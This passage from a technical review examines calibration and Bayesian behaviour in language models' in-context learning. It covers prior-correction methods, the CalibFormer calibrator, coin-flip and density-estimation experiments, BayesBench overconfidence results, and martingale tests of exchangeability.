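The correction also requires the true share of each label, which cannot be estimated reliably from a handful of examples. The researchers tried two standard ways of estimating the shares, found the results too unstable, and assumed equal shares, as earlier work had done. This assumption suits balanced benchmarks but can make the probabilities less accurate on other data. For example, if 10% of messages are toxic and a calibrated model gives a typical message a 0.10 probability of being toxic, the correction raises it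 to 0.50.

### Better estimates of the skew

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) points out that "N/A" is a poor test input for tasks where the model must judge whether one text answers or supports another. If both texts are "N/A", the model leans towards "yes" because they match, not because of its prior. On one such task, contextual calibration cut the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%.

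*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own unlabelled texts and averages over several such strings. Zhou and colleagues' batch calibration instead averages the model's log probability for each label over a batch of unlabelled test inputs, then subtracts that average from the label's log probability in each prediction. About ten inputs were enough for good results. The table gives average accuracy on 13 tasks with one-shot prompts.

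| Model | No correction | "N/A" | Random words | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 81.1% |

Batch calibration cannot distinguish bias in the model from an uneven mix of labels in the batch. If nine of the ten reviews in a batch are positive, it treats much of the model's correct preference for "positive" as bias.

Generative calibration has the model write 100 new reviews by continuing the prompt, then averages the label probabilities the model assigns to them. In the notation above, this average estimates p(y) directly, and the method needs no outside inputs.

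The researchers measured its F1 score on 12 classification tasks, using 12 models with 774 million to 33 billion parameters and two, four or eight examples. The largest gain was 27 points, for the smallest model with two examples. With four examples, the corrected GPT2-XL averaged 0.64, while an uncorrected model 20 times its size averaged 0.57. The method also made results much less dependent on the choice of examples. For GPT2-XL on news topics, the standard deviation fell from 0.25 to 0.03, while with contextual calibration it was 0.10.

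Other methods relax different parts of the scheme. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a small trained network to track how each successive example shifts the prior. *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration* (2024) fits a more flexible correction using 10 to 100 extra labelled examples. All of these methods need a known, finite list of labels, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, so they do not work for open-ended answers.

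### Methods scored by accuracy

Despite their names, these methods were not designed to make confidence match accuracy. Zhao and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean "calibration" in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale before use, not in the statistical sense. Their published formula also passes the corrected numbers through a softmax. This does not affect which label scores highest, but for an unbiased prompt with two labels it would turn a probability of 1 into 0.88.

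The results reported so far are all for accuracy or F1, and newer work often uses similar measures. *RBCorr* (2026) compared contextual calibration, batch calibration and its own method on Llama 3.1 8B, using accuracy and how evenly the model chose among the answer options.

Removing a skew toward one label can leave a model overconfident. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "positive" for half of the reviews and 0.95 to "negative" for the other half, and is right 80% of the time in both cases. The two labels already have equal shares of the predictions, so the correction changes nothing, and the model is still overconfident by 15 percentage points.

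Correcting skewed label probabilities can improve calibration when the skew causes much of the error. Li and colleagues applied batch calibration to Flan-T5-large with three examples in the prompt and measured both accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE).

| Task | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (ANLI) | 0.351 | 0.043 | 52.2% | 61.3% |
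| Five-point sentiment (SST-5) | 0.183 | 0.103 | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| Manifestos | 0.476 | 0.072 | 19.3% | 31.0% |
| Hate speech | 0.271 | 0.117 | 40.2% | 45.1% |

The error fell sharply on all four tasks, including five-point sentiment, where accuracy hardly changed. It fell just as sharply on Manifestos, from 0.432 to 0.036, when the prompt contained no examples, so the examples cannot have been the only source of the problem there.

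These are the best figures for the skew account, but they come from one small model and from a paper that reports some impossible values for calibration error elsewhere. The correction also lowered the F1 score on intent detection from 40 to 12.

### Errors that a shift cannot fix

Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, separate the part of the error that a prior correction can reach from the part that it cannot. For any label compared with a reference label,

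true log-odds = model's log-odds + label marginal shift + class-conditional shift

A prior correction changes only the label marginal shift, which is the same for every input. The class-conditional shift depends on the input and is zero only if the model has correctly learned how inputs relate to labels. If a model tends to rank inputs backwards, moving the cut-off cannot make it much better than guessing.

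Gundem and colleagues therefore replace the model's log-odds m with w × m + b. The intercept b corrects the prior, as before. A slope w between 0 and 1 makes the model less confident, and a negative slope reverses its ranking. They fit w and b to the prompt's examples, using some as a shorter prompt and the rest as test questions.

On five-point sentiment with eight examples, Qwen2-7B was right 24% of the time without correction and 25% with prior corrections. Fitting a slope and intercept raised this to 44%, and the fitted slope for "negative" compared with "very negative" was −0.19. So the assumption that the model has learned how inputs relate to labels looks reasonable for telling good reviews from bad ones, but not for telling neighbouring grades apart. The main results were again F1 scores, which do not measure whether the corrected probabilities were calibrated.

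Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrate to Discriminate*, tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models on five classification tasks, with no examples and with ten, and found that answers were about equally accurate at every level of confidence. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, a fitted correction can lower it to match the average accuracy, but the corrected confidence still won't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

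Skew alone could produce some of this pattern. In the earlier example with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, a "positive" answer with 0.80 confidence is right half the time. A "negative" answer with 0.55 confidence is right 83% of the time, because the model gave it despite a strong bias toward "positive". Within each label, higher confidence still goes with higher accuracy, but pooling the two labels hides this.

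Cheng and colleagues suspect instead that the model classifies each input in isolation, so its probabilities are not comparable across inputs. They added other unlabelled inputs to the prompt for comparison and averaged the results over several sets of these inputs. The ECE fell steeply as they used more sets, and with no labelled examples in the prompt, the F1 score of Llama 3 8B rose from 0.52 to 0.74.

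### A calibrator that reads the model's record

Dhar and colleagues target calibration directly, using the labeled examples in the prompt. Before a language model reaches each example's label, it assigns probabilities to the possible labels. Comparing these probabilities with the actual labels shows how well the model has been doing on the task.

Their calibrator, CalibFormer, is a small transformer with 0.61 million parameters that reads this record and predicts whether the model's next answer will be right. At each position in the prompt it receives five numbers:

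- the probability of the model's top label for the current input
- the probability of its second label
- whether its top label for the previous example was right
- the probability it gave to the previous example's true label
- the squared shortfall of that probability from 1

For instance, if the model gave the previous example's true label a probability of 0.3, the last two numbers are 0.3 and 0.49. CalibFormer does not use the text, the label names or the model's internals, so it can work on new tasks and models.

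After CalibFormer predicts a confidence, a search finds the temperature that gives the model's top label exactly that probability. The same temperature rescales the other labels. As with ordinary temperature scaling, accuracy stays the same. With only two labels, the top label's rescaled probability cannot fall below 0.5, even if CalibFormer predicts that the answer is more likely wrong than right.

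Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on the records of three models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b). The ten training tasks had between 2 and 70 labels and included sentiment, topic and toxicity classification. For each combination of model and task, they made 5,000 records, each with 20 examples and a final question. They excluded the first five positions from the training loss so that CalibFormer would have to rely on the record instead of memorising how hard each task usually is.

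The three models were overconfident in similar ways, so the researchers also altered some records. In some, they flattened the model's probabilities. In others, they replaced the true labels with labels drawn from a flattened version of the model's predictions. Slight flattening of the distribution used to draw labels makes the model look nearly calibrated, while heavy flattening makes it look confident but often wrong. Training took less than half an hour on one high-end chip.

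### Results on new models and tasks

The test used four models and eight tasks that were not used in training. The tasks included choosing software tools, detecting toxic comments, answering medical questions and sorting requests into 60 intents. Dhar and colleagues chose the examples in the prompt either at random or for their similarity to the test input. The main comparison was with temperature scaling, fitted separately to each prompt's examples. The table gives average smooth ECEs, using the better of two versions of temperature scaling in each row.

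| Model | Examples | No correction | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Random | 25.7% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| | Similar | 18.3% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Random | 20.9% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| | Similar | 18.0% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Random | 10.2% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| | Similar | 8.3% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Random | 12.2% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| | Similar | 10.2% | 6.6% | 4.0% |

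CalibFormer had the lowest average in every row. Each test run had only 200 or 300 questions, so some of the remaining error is probably due to chance. The Gemini results cover only four of the eight tasks.

In-context calibration estimates the skew in label probabilities by removing each example from the prompt in turn and predicting its label, then corrects for that skew. On Phi-4-mini with random examples, it raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 25.7% to 27.8% and lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 56.2%, though it helped on two of the eight tasks. A few examples give little information for estimating a prior over dozens of labels, so this result is evidence against this way of estimating the skew as well as against correcting for it. The comparison did not include contextual, batch or generative calibration.

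Dhar and colleagues also argue that prior corrections are unsuitable when the examples resemble the test input. If the five examples most similar to a customer's request all concern refunds, the model's lean towards "refund" is probably correct, and subtracting it would discard good evidence.

Another competing method, averaging over five random orders of the examples, lowered Phi-4-mini's error only from 25.7% to 21.4% and needed five runs of the model for each question.

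### Which parts of the calibrator matter

The researchers removed or replaced parts of CalibFormer and measured the average error across the three open-weight models, which was 18.12% without any correction.

| Version | ECE |
|---|---|
| Full CalibFormer | 5.41% |
| Only confidence and correctness as inputs | 5.47% |
| No altered records in training | 5.72% |
| Logistic regression on averages of the record | 5.74% |
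| Half the training data | 5.83% |
| Predicts a temperature instead of a confidence | 7.50% |
| Also sees a numerical summary of each text | 8.46% |

Logistic regression, a simple method, achieved about 97% of the reduction using little more than averages of the record. The order of successes and failures, which only a sequence model can use, added very little. The extra inputs helped somewhat more when the prompt had few examples and the task had many labels.

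Giving the calibrator information about the text made it worse, because it memorised features of the training tasks. When the researchers scrambled those features during training, so that only similarities between texts remained, the error fell to 5.70%, still slightly higher than without the text.

CalibFormer does not always beat temperature scaling. On a test of when to call a tool, with randomly chosen examples in the prompt, Phi-4-mini's error was 13.1% with CalibFormer and 11.4% with temperature scaling. CalibFormer can also harm a model that is already well calibrated. On one set of product reviews, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's error from 4.3% to 6.3% when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the input.

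CalibFormer also needs the model's probabilities for both the examples and the final question. If an interface does not return probabilities for text in the prompt, a prompt with eight examples requires eight more calls. On Phi-4-mini, CalibFormer also worked well with probabilities estimated from 20 samples, but sampling quickly increases the number of calls.

### Evidence that the model left unused

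A model with CalibFormer attached is no longer off-the-shelf. The user does not have to train anything, but someone has already fitted the correction to thousands of labelled records.

CalibFormer uses both the model's record on the examples in the prompt and general patterns in how other models go wrong. Temperature scaling uses only the record, and it still cut Phi-4-mini's error from 25.7% to 9.1%. The prompt therefore contained usable evidence that Phi-4-mini was overconfident, and the model's own probabilities did not reflect it.

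The case is less clear for the better models. Dhar and colleagues also report the Brier score, which is the squared loss summed over all labels and, unlike the ECE, rewards a model for telling inputs apart. With random examples, temperature scaling improved this score for Phi-4-mini and Gemma but made it worse for the other two. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, temperature scaling raised it from 0.246 to at least 0.254, while CalibFormer lowered it to 0.223. When a model is only mildly overconfident, the record of a few examples may be too noisy to use on its own, in which case much of CalibFormer's improvement came from experience with other models.

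An ideal Bayesian predictor already uses the whole prompt, including how well it predicted the examples, so such a calibrator could not improve its predictions on average over the tasks its prior describes. The models that Dhar and colleagues tested fall short of that ideal on these eight tasks, perhaps because of their post-training.

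## Whether predictions approach the true frequencies as examples accumulate

With a biased coin, the experimenter sets the true probability and can compare it with the model's prediction after any number of flips. In two earlier studies of this kind, predictions moved towards the true frequencies as examples accumulated, but in a 2026 benchmark, larger models' predictions often went well past them.

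### Showing flips and stating the bias

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested small open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, in base and instruction-tuned versions. They gave each model an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", read the probabilities it assigned to "heads" and "tails", and rescaled them to sum to one. They used 50 wordings of the sentence so that the results would not depend on any one wording.

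With no flips in the prompt, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. This isn't necessarily a failure of likelihood training, because people may write "heads" more often than "tails". Some of the models' tokenizers split "tails" into two tokens, which suggests that it was the rarer word.

The researchers then stated the bias in the prompt, with sentences of the form "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." This had little effect on the base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever the stated figure. The tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

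Gupta and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a coin, this is the gap between the model's probability of heads and the true probability. A model that gives heads a 70% probability when the coin lands on heads 20% of the time has an error of 0.5.

Showing the flips worked much better than stating the bias. Three flips considerably improved both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and more flips improved them further. Some error remained after 100 flips. A little of it is unavoidable, because even an ideal forecaster who has seen 100 flips of a 75% coin will be off by about 0.035 on average. In similar tests with dice, the base models gained more from examples than the tuned ones.

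Larger models were no better at this. In the Pythia family of base models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model often had higher errors than the smaller ones.

### Poor priors or poor updating

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models update on flips roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of the remaining error comes from poor starting beliefs. To test this, they showed models 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They compared the models' predictions with a formula that keeps running counts of heads and tails. At each flip, the formula multiplies both counts by a discount factor γ and then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. Its prediction is

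heads count / (heads count + tails count)

If γ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating and every flip counts equally. If γ is below 1, older flips count for less, and the total count levels off at 1/(1 − γ) as the sequence grows. The table gives the best-fitting values of γ for each model, with that limit in brackets.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 (8.4 flips) | 0.47 (1.9 flips) |
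| Mistral 7B | 0.69 (3.2 flips) | 0.91 (11.2 flips) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 (2.0 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 (8.2 flips) | – |
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 (1.5 flips) | – |

These are very short memories. Once the total count has levelled off, each new flip moves the prediction to

γ × old prediction + (1 − γ) × (1 for heads, 0 for tails)

Suppose the predicted probability of heads is 0.75 and the next flip is tails. The prediction falls to 0.66 with the discount factor for base Llama and to 0.35 with the factor for tuned Llama. A forecaster with a uniform prior who had counted 75 heads in 100 flips would move only from 0.745 to 0.738.

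A predictor with γ below 1 never converges to the true frequency. Its predictions are right on average over many sequences, but they keep fluctuating within a single sequence. For a coin with a constant 75% chance of heads, their standard deviation would be about 0.11 with base Llama's γ and 0.26 with tuned Llama's, and more flips would not reduce it.

This makes it hard to attribute errors late in a long prompt to the starting beliefs. With a factor of 0.88, the starting belief keeps about 8% of its original weight after 20 flips. By 100 flips it has almost none, so the remaining error must come from how the model updates. Gupta and colleagues' explanation fits the first few flips much better than the later ones.

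One could defend their view by treating the discounting of older flips as part of the prior. A Bayesian who thinks that coins may change would give recent flips more weight, and the coin in this test did change. But then almost any pattern of updating could pass as correct updating from an odd prior. Discounting also causes errors when the coin stays the same, whether or not it counts as part of the prior.

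Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, ran similar tests with dice and with numbers drawn around a shifting average. All the discount factors were again below 1, and they were lower for the tuned models. In the coin study, the tuned model had the lower factor in two of the three pairs, but the higher one in the Mistral pair. Zhang, Yang and Wang call the updating principled because the difference between each model and its best-fitting discounted formula was typically under 13% of the total error. However, the rest of the error includes any that the discounting causes.

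In both studies the true probabilities changed halfway through, which is when discounting earlier examples helps. Neither study fitted a discount factor to a source that stayed constant, so these factors may overstate how quickly earlier examples lose influence in an ordinary prompt.

### Learning a curve from a list of numbers

Results from a harder task suggest that base models can use many more than eight observations. In *Density Estimation with LLMs*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) prompted models from the LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral families with only comma-separated two-digit numbers, drawn independently from a distribution they chose. They read the model's probabilities for the ten possible first digits and then, for each first digit, its probabilities for the ten possible second digits. Together these give the model's prediction for the next number as a probability curve over 100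 values.

When the prompt held very few numbers, the predicted distribution was nearly flat. The prediction approached the true distribution as the list grew, and for LLaMA-2 13B the improvement usually levelled off by about 200 numbers. The models came close to bell curves and uniform distributions, both wide and narrow. They also converged on distributions with very heavy tails, but more erratically, because extreme numbers kept appearing.

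Liu and colleagues found that the path of these predictions resembled kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method. It places a small bump on every observed number and averages the bumps:

estimate at x = (1 / nh) × Σ K((x − Xᵢ) / h)

Here X₁ to Xₙ are the observed numbers, K is the shape of the bump and h is its width. Wide bumps blur the curve and narrow ones make it spiky, so statisticians usually reduce h in proportion to n^(−1/5) as data accumulate. Going from 10 numbers to 200 then divides the width by 1.8.

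The researchers fitted a width and a shape to LLaMA's prediction at each length of the list. The shape was

K(x) ∝ exp(−|bx|ˢ)

where b keeps the spread constant. With s = 2 the bump is a bell curve, and with lower values it has a sharper peak and longer tails. For a narrow bell-shaped target, s rose from about 0.1 to about 1, and the width shrank much faster than n^(−1/5). So LLaMA gave extra probability to numbers it had already seen, a little to numbers far away, and less to the distant ones as the list grew.

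A method with two adjustable numbers at every step could be flexible enough to fit anything. Liu and colleagues checked this by fitting it to a Bayesian histogram, which counts how often each value has occurred and adds one imaginary observation to every count. The fit was poor, so flexibility alone does not explain the method's match with LLaMA. The match also held for irregular, randomly generated curves.

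The models were biased towards bell curves. When the target was a wide uniform distribution, LLaMA's prediction first approached the closest bell curve, stayed near it for a while, and then moved to the flat shape. This bias may reflect a sensible prior, since bell curves are common in real data. It could also be a by-product of the method, because averaging bumps tends to produce bell-like curves.

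The histogram converged more slowly than the other methods, even though it follows Bayes' rule exactly. Its prior counts as 100 imaginary observations, one for each value, and these are still a third of the total after 200 real ones. A value that came up in 10 of 200 draws would get 11/300, or 3.7%, instead of 5%. LLaMA converged faster because it gave neighbouring values similar probabilities. A model that departs from a Bayesian reference can therefore be closer to the true frequencies.

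The results are hard to explain if the model uses only a few observations. Eight numbers might be enough to locate a narrow bell curve, but not to tell a uniform distribution from a bell curve of similar width. The heavy discounting in the coin experiments therefore does not seem to be a fixed property of language models.

### Larger models that overshoot

The evidence against convergence comes mainly from *BayesBench*, in which Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models: LLaMA 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. They showed each model 100 flips of coins that landed on heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. In the prompt, they told the model that the coin had an unknown bias and asked it to predict the next flip, replying only with A for heads or B for tails.

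In the main experiment, each coin flip arrived in a separate message, and the model's turns contained only the word "Noted." Before each prediction, the researchers also gave the running totals of heads and tails, so the models did not have to count or remember the flips. The reference answer was the posterior predictive probability under a uniform prior.

The predictions for the three coins moved apart as flips accumulated, more clearly in larger models, but often by the wrong amount. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved towards 0 or 1 when the reference was still far from both.

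A strong preference for one answer letter could also explain the results for small models. Samanta and colleagues asked every question twice, with the meanings of A and B swapped, and averaged the two probabilities of heads. This is a reasonable way to cancel a mild preference, but a model that always answered A would give heads a probability of 1 in one version and 0 in the other. The average of 0.5 would make the model look cautious even if it had ignored the flips.

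For LLaMA 8B, the average gap between the prediction and the reference ranged from 6.6 to 24.9 percentage points across the three coins. The 25% and 75% coins are mirror images, so a model that treated heads and tails alike should have had about the same error on both. LLaMA 8B's errors on these two coins differed by more than five points, which suggests that it, too, is biased toward one side.

For Qwen 3B, the researchers also varied the number of flips in each message. The errors are in percentage points, averaged over the three coins.

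| Flips per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 26.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 18.2 |

A forecaster who ignored the flips and always answered 0.5 would have an error of about 18 points. Qwen 3B had an error of 26.4 points with one flip per message, and its best result was only slightly better than the forecaster's. Staying too close to 0.5 cannot explain an error of 26.4, so with single flips the model must often have overshot the true frequency or moved from 0.5 in the wrong direction.

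### What overshooting costs

Moving towards the right side of 0.5 can be worse than not moving at all. Suppose a coin lands on heads 75% of the time and a model predicts 0.95. The extra log loss per flip, using logarithms to base 2 so that the unit is the bit, is

0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.95) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.05) ≈ 0.32 bits

If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a model that predicts heads with probability 0.5 loses 0.19 bits per flip compared with predicting the true frequency. Over 100 flips, it loses about 19 bits, while an overconfident model that predicts about 0.95 loses about 32. A prediction of about 0.92 gives the same loss as 0.5, and the loss grows quickly above that, reaching 0.86 bits per flip at 0.99.

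Accuracy does not measure overconfidence. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.75, 0.95 or 0.99 will pick heads every time and be right on 75% of flips. A larger model can therefore be better at identifying the more likely side and still give less useful probabilities than a model that learned nothing from the examples.

### Knowing the user but not the rating

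A second experiment in BayesBench tests separately whether a model can infer a hidden cause and whether it can predict what that cause produces. Samanta and colleagues grouped users of MovieLens, a film-rating service, into four types with different tastes. They showed a model 50 ratings by one simulated user and asked which type the user was and how that user would rate another film. They replaced titles and genres with labels such as "Item 14" so the model could not rely on prior knowledge of the films.

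The table gives the total variation distance from the Bayesian answer, in percentage points.

| Model | User type | Film rating |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| LLaMA 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| LLaMA 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type, but their probabilities for the rating were further from the Bayesian ones. Qwen 32B was second best at identifying the type and worst at matching the Bayesian probabilities for the rating. Telling a model which type it had just inferred improved its average predicted rating in some cases, but the gains were modest and uneven.

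Part of the gap is due to the set-up. The prompt gave the models only each type's average rating for the 50 films, while the Bayesian reference used the full spread of ratings. To stop models from looking up the answer, the prompt also left out how each type rated the film in question, which the reference did use. A model could therefore have matched the reference only by luck.

Overconfidence would explain why larger models did worse than smaller ones, while missing information does not, since all of them got the same prompt. If the right probabilities for one to five stars are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, a model that puts everything on three stars gets the average right but is 60 points away from the right probabilities. Samanta and colleagues found that the error in the average rating generally fell or levelled off as ratings accumulated, which fits this explanation.

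### Why the results conflict

The number of examples is not the main reason for the conflict, because Gupta and colleagues and Samanta and colleagues both tested up to 100 flips. That is enough for an ideal forecaster to come within a few percentage points of the true rate. Longer sequences may still help some models, since Chlon and colleagues found a low error at 256 observations.

Splitting the flips over many messages accounts for some of the error in small models. Their predictions changed visibly when Samanta and colleagues put the whole history into one prompt. The change was smaller in larger models, which were poorly calibrated in both formats, so splitting the flips did not cause their overshooting.

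Instruction tuning is a more likely cause. Liu and colleagues studied base models, which have not had this tuning, and BayesBench includes none. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) shows how strongly tuning can concentrate probabilities when a model is asked to pick one of 30 numbers at random. One base model, OLMo-2-7B, gave its most likely number a probability of 0.045, close to the ideal 0.033. Another base model gave its most likely number, 17, a probability of 0.178, and its tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993. However, these prompts contained no examples to learn from, and the tuned Llama 3.1 8B still improved as Gupta and colleagues showed it more coin flips.

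Scale may also have different effects before and after tuning. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found that across five model families, larger and more capable base models changed their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem when given new evidence. A model can be consistent in this way and still start from a bad prior, but the finding makes it less likely that size alone causes overshooting. The tuned models that Gupta and colleagues tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show what happens at 32 or 70 billion.

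The wording of the question probably matters just as much. Gupta and colleagues had models finish a sentence about a flip that had already happened, and they started the tuned models' replies with the same kind of sentence. Such a sentence would naturally end in "heads" about as often as the coin lands on heads. Samanta and colleagues asked for a prediction and allowed only a one-letter reply. For a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time, the best strategy is to predict heads every time, which is right for 75% of flips. Predicting heads at random 75% of the time would be right for only 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²). If training rewarded a model for correct answers, it should put nearly all its probability on heads, so the overshooting may come from choosing the best guess rather than from misjudging how often the coin lands on heads.

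*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports this distinction. When asked for a list of 20 draws instead of a single one, the tuned model came within 0.10 of the target distribution on all five tasks, and the base model did so on three. The tuned model had the right frequencies available, even though it could not sample from them in single draws.

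A direct test would give the base and tuned versions of a large model the same flips, once with a sentence to finish and once with a request for a prediction. If the model is making a best guess, it should also give extreme predictions for a fair coin whenever one side is ahead. Averaging across sequences would hide these extremes, because heads and tails each lead in about half of them.

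## Whether sensitivity to example order rules out sound probabilities

Reordering the examples in a prompt can move a model's prediction from close to the true frequency to far from it. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 was biased towards whichever label came last in the prompt. Some researchers conclude from results like this that in-context learning is not Bayesian inference. Others accept the results but reply that order often makes a model's probabilities only slightly worse.

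### Why a Bayesian prediction ignores order

Suppose the examples z₁ to zₙ are independent draws from a source with an unknown parameter θ, such as a coin's bias. A Bayesian forecaster with prior π(θ) gives the whole sequence the probability

p(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ p(z₁ | θ) × … × p(zₙ | θ) × π(θ) dθ

The product of the examples' probabilities is the same in any order. If a coin lands heads with probability θ, eight heads and two tails contribute θ⁸(1 − θ)² however they are arranged. The prediction for the next example is the probability of the sequence with that example divided by the probability of the sequence without it, so it doesn't depend on the order of the earlier examples either.

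De Finetti's theorem gives the converse. Roughly, if a forecaster's probabilities for sequences of every length do not depend on order, they equal those of a Bayesian with some prior over θ. A forecaster who makes different predictions from the same flips in different orders can justify them only by suspecting that the source changes over time, because any prior over a fixed bias gives the same prediction for every order.

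### The martingale property

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability that involves data the model makes up. After seeing n examples, a forecaster should give the same prediction for the next example as for one further ahead:

p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

for every k. This follows from exchangeability because swapping positions n + 1 and n + k makes no difference. To compute the left-hand side, one has the model invent the examples in between, reads off its prediction, and averages over many such runs. The invented examples contain no new information about the source, so they may change the prediction in a single run but not on average. This is the martingale property. (A martingale is a random quantity whose expected future value is its present value.)

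A forecaster with a uniform prior who has seen eight heads in ten flips gives heads a probability of 0.75. If the forecaster invents one more flip, it is heads with probability 0.75, which moves the prediction to 10/13, and tails with probability 0.25, which moves it to 9/13. The average is

0.75 × 10/13 + 0.25 × 9/13 = 0.75

so the prediction has not moved on average.

A model that fails the martingale test cannot be exchangeable, but a model that passes may still be sensitive to order. For example, the discounting formula that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin flips passes exactly. With a discount factor of 0.88 and a current prediction of 0.75, a simulated head moves the prediction to 0.78 and a simulated tail moves it to 0.66. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.66, which is again 0.75. Yet the formula gives recent flips more weight, so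 its predictions depend on order.

### A clinical trial with invented patients

Falck and colleagues use the example of a drug trial to explain why this matters. A company compares a new headache medicine with ibuprofen in 100 patients, 50 on each, and records who is free of symptoms after four hours. Halfway through, the company considers stopping early. It gives the first 50 records to a language model, uses the model to generate the other 50 one at a time, and calculates the result of the completed trial. It repeats this many times and continues the trial only if the new medicine does well enough on average.

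Suppose 15 of the first 25 patients on the new medicine recovered. Under a uniform prior, the next patient on it and the last one on the list both have a 16/27 chance of recovery, or 59%. If the model's recovery rate instead climbs steadily from 59% to 69% as it invents patients, the invented half averages 64%, and the medicine looks better to the company than its data justify. The result also depends on which patient the model invents first, although the trial's design makes their order irrelevant.

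The company might also use the spread of results across the completed trials to judge how much it would learn from the remaining patients. For a Bayesian forecaster, this spread comes partly from uncertainty about the true recovery rate, which more patients would reduce, and partly from chance. If the model's predictions drift as it invents data, the company can't separate the two this way.

### Three synthetic experiments

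Falck and colleagues ran three experiments in which they knew the true source:

- Coin flips, with a 1 coming up 30%, 50% or 70% of the time.
- Numbers from a bell curve with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a variance of 1.
- Short patient records, in which half the patients had a fever and the chance of a disease was 70% with a fever and 30% without.

The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though not every model in every experiment. They told the models in the prompt that the data were independent and came from one fixed source, so there was no reason to predict a change in the source. For the coins and the bell curves, they showed the model 20, 50 or 100 observations and usually had it continue the list 200 times.

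The researchers calculated three statistics from these continuations. T₁ measures drift by subtracting the average of the second half of the invented values from the average of the first half. T₂ measures how much more closely an invented value is related to the next value than to one several places later. A Bayesian forecaster's values should show no drift and no effect of distance, so both statistics should be close to zero. The researchers compared them with the range that a real Bayesian forecaster produced in 95% of simulations.

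The third statistic, T₃, measures remaining uncertainty about the source. It estimates the coin's bias separately from each continuation and takes the range that holds the middle half of the estimates. When the continuations get longer in proportion to the data, this range should shrink roughly as 1/√n, so with four times as many flips it should be about half as wide.

On coin flips, most models stayed within the Bayesian range when they generated half as many flips as the prompt contained. GPT-4 was the main exception. More models fell outside the range when they generated twice as many flips as the prompt contained. In the longest test, Llama 2 and Mistral were given 100 flips and generated 1,000, and their continuations drifted steadily towards 1.

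The models did worse on the bell curves. Many passed when the mean was 0, but when it was −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on short continuations. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian reference.

GPT-3.5 passed the drift tests on the bell curve with a mean of −1 but was still overconfident. A Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 but is unsure of the mean should produce numbers with a variance slightly above 1. GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of only 0.71. If its mean was right, a range that it treated as 95% likely would contain only about 90% of real draws.

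T₃ shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when the prompt contained few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

### What the failures show

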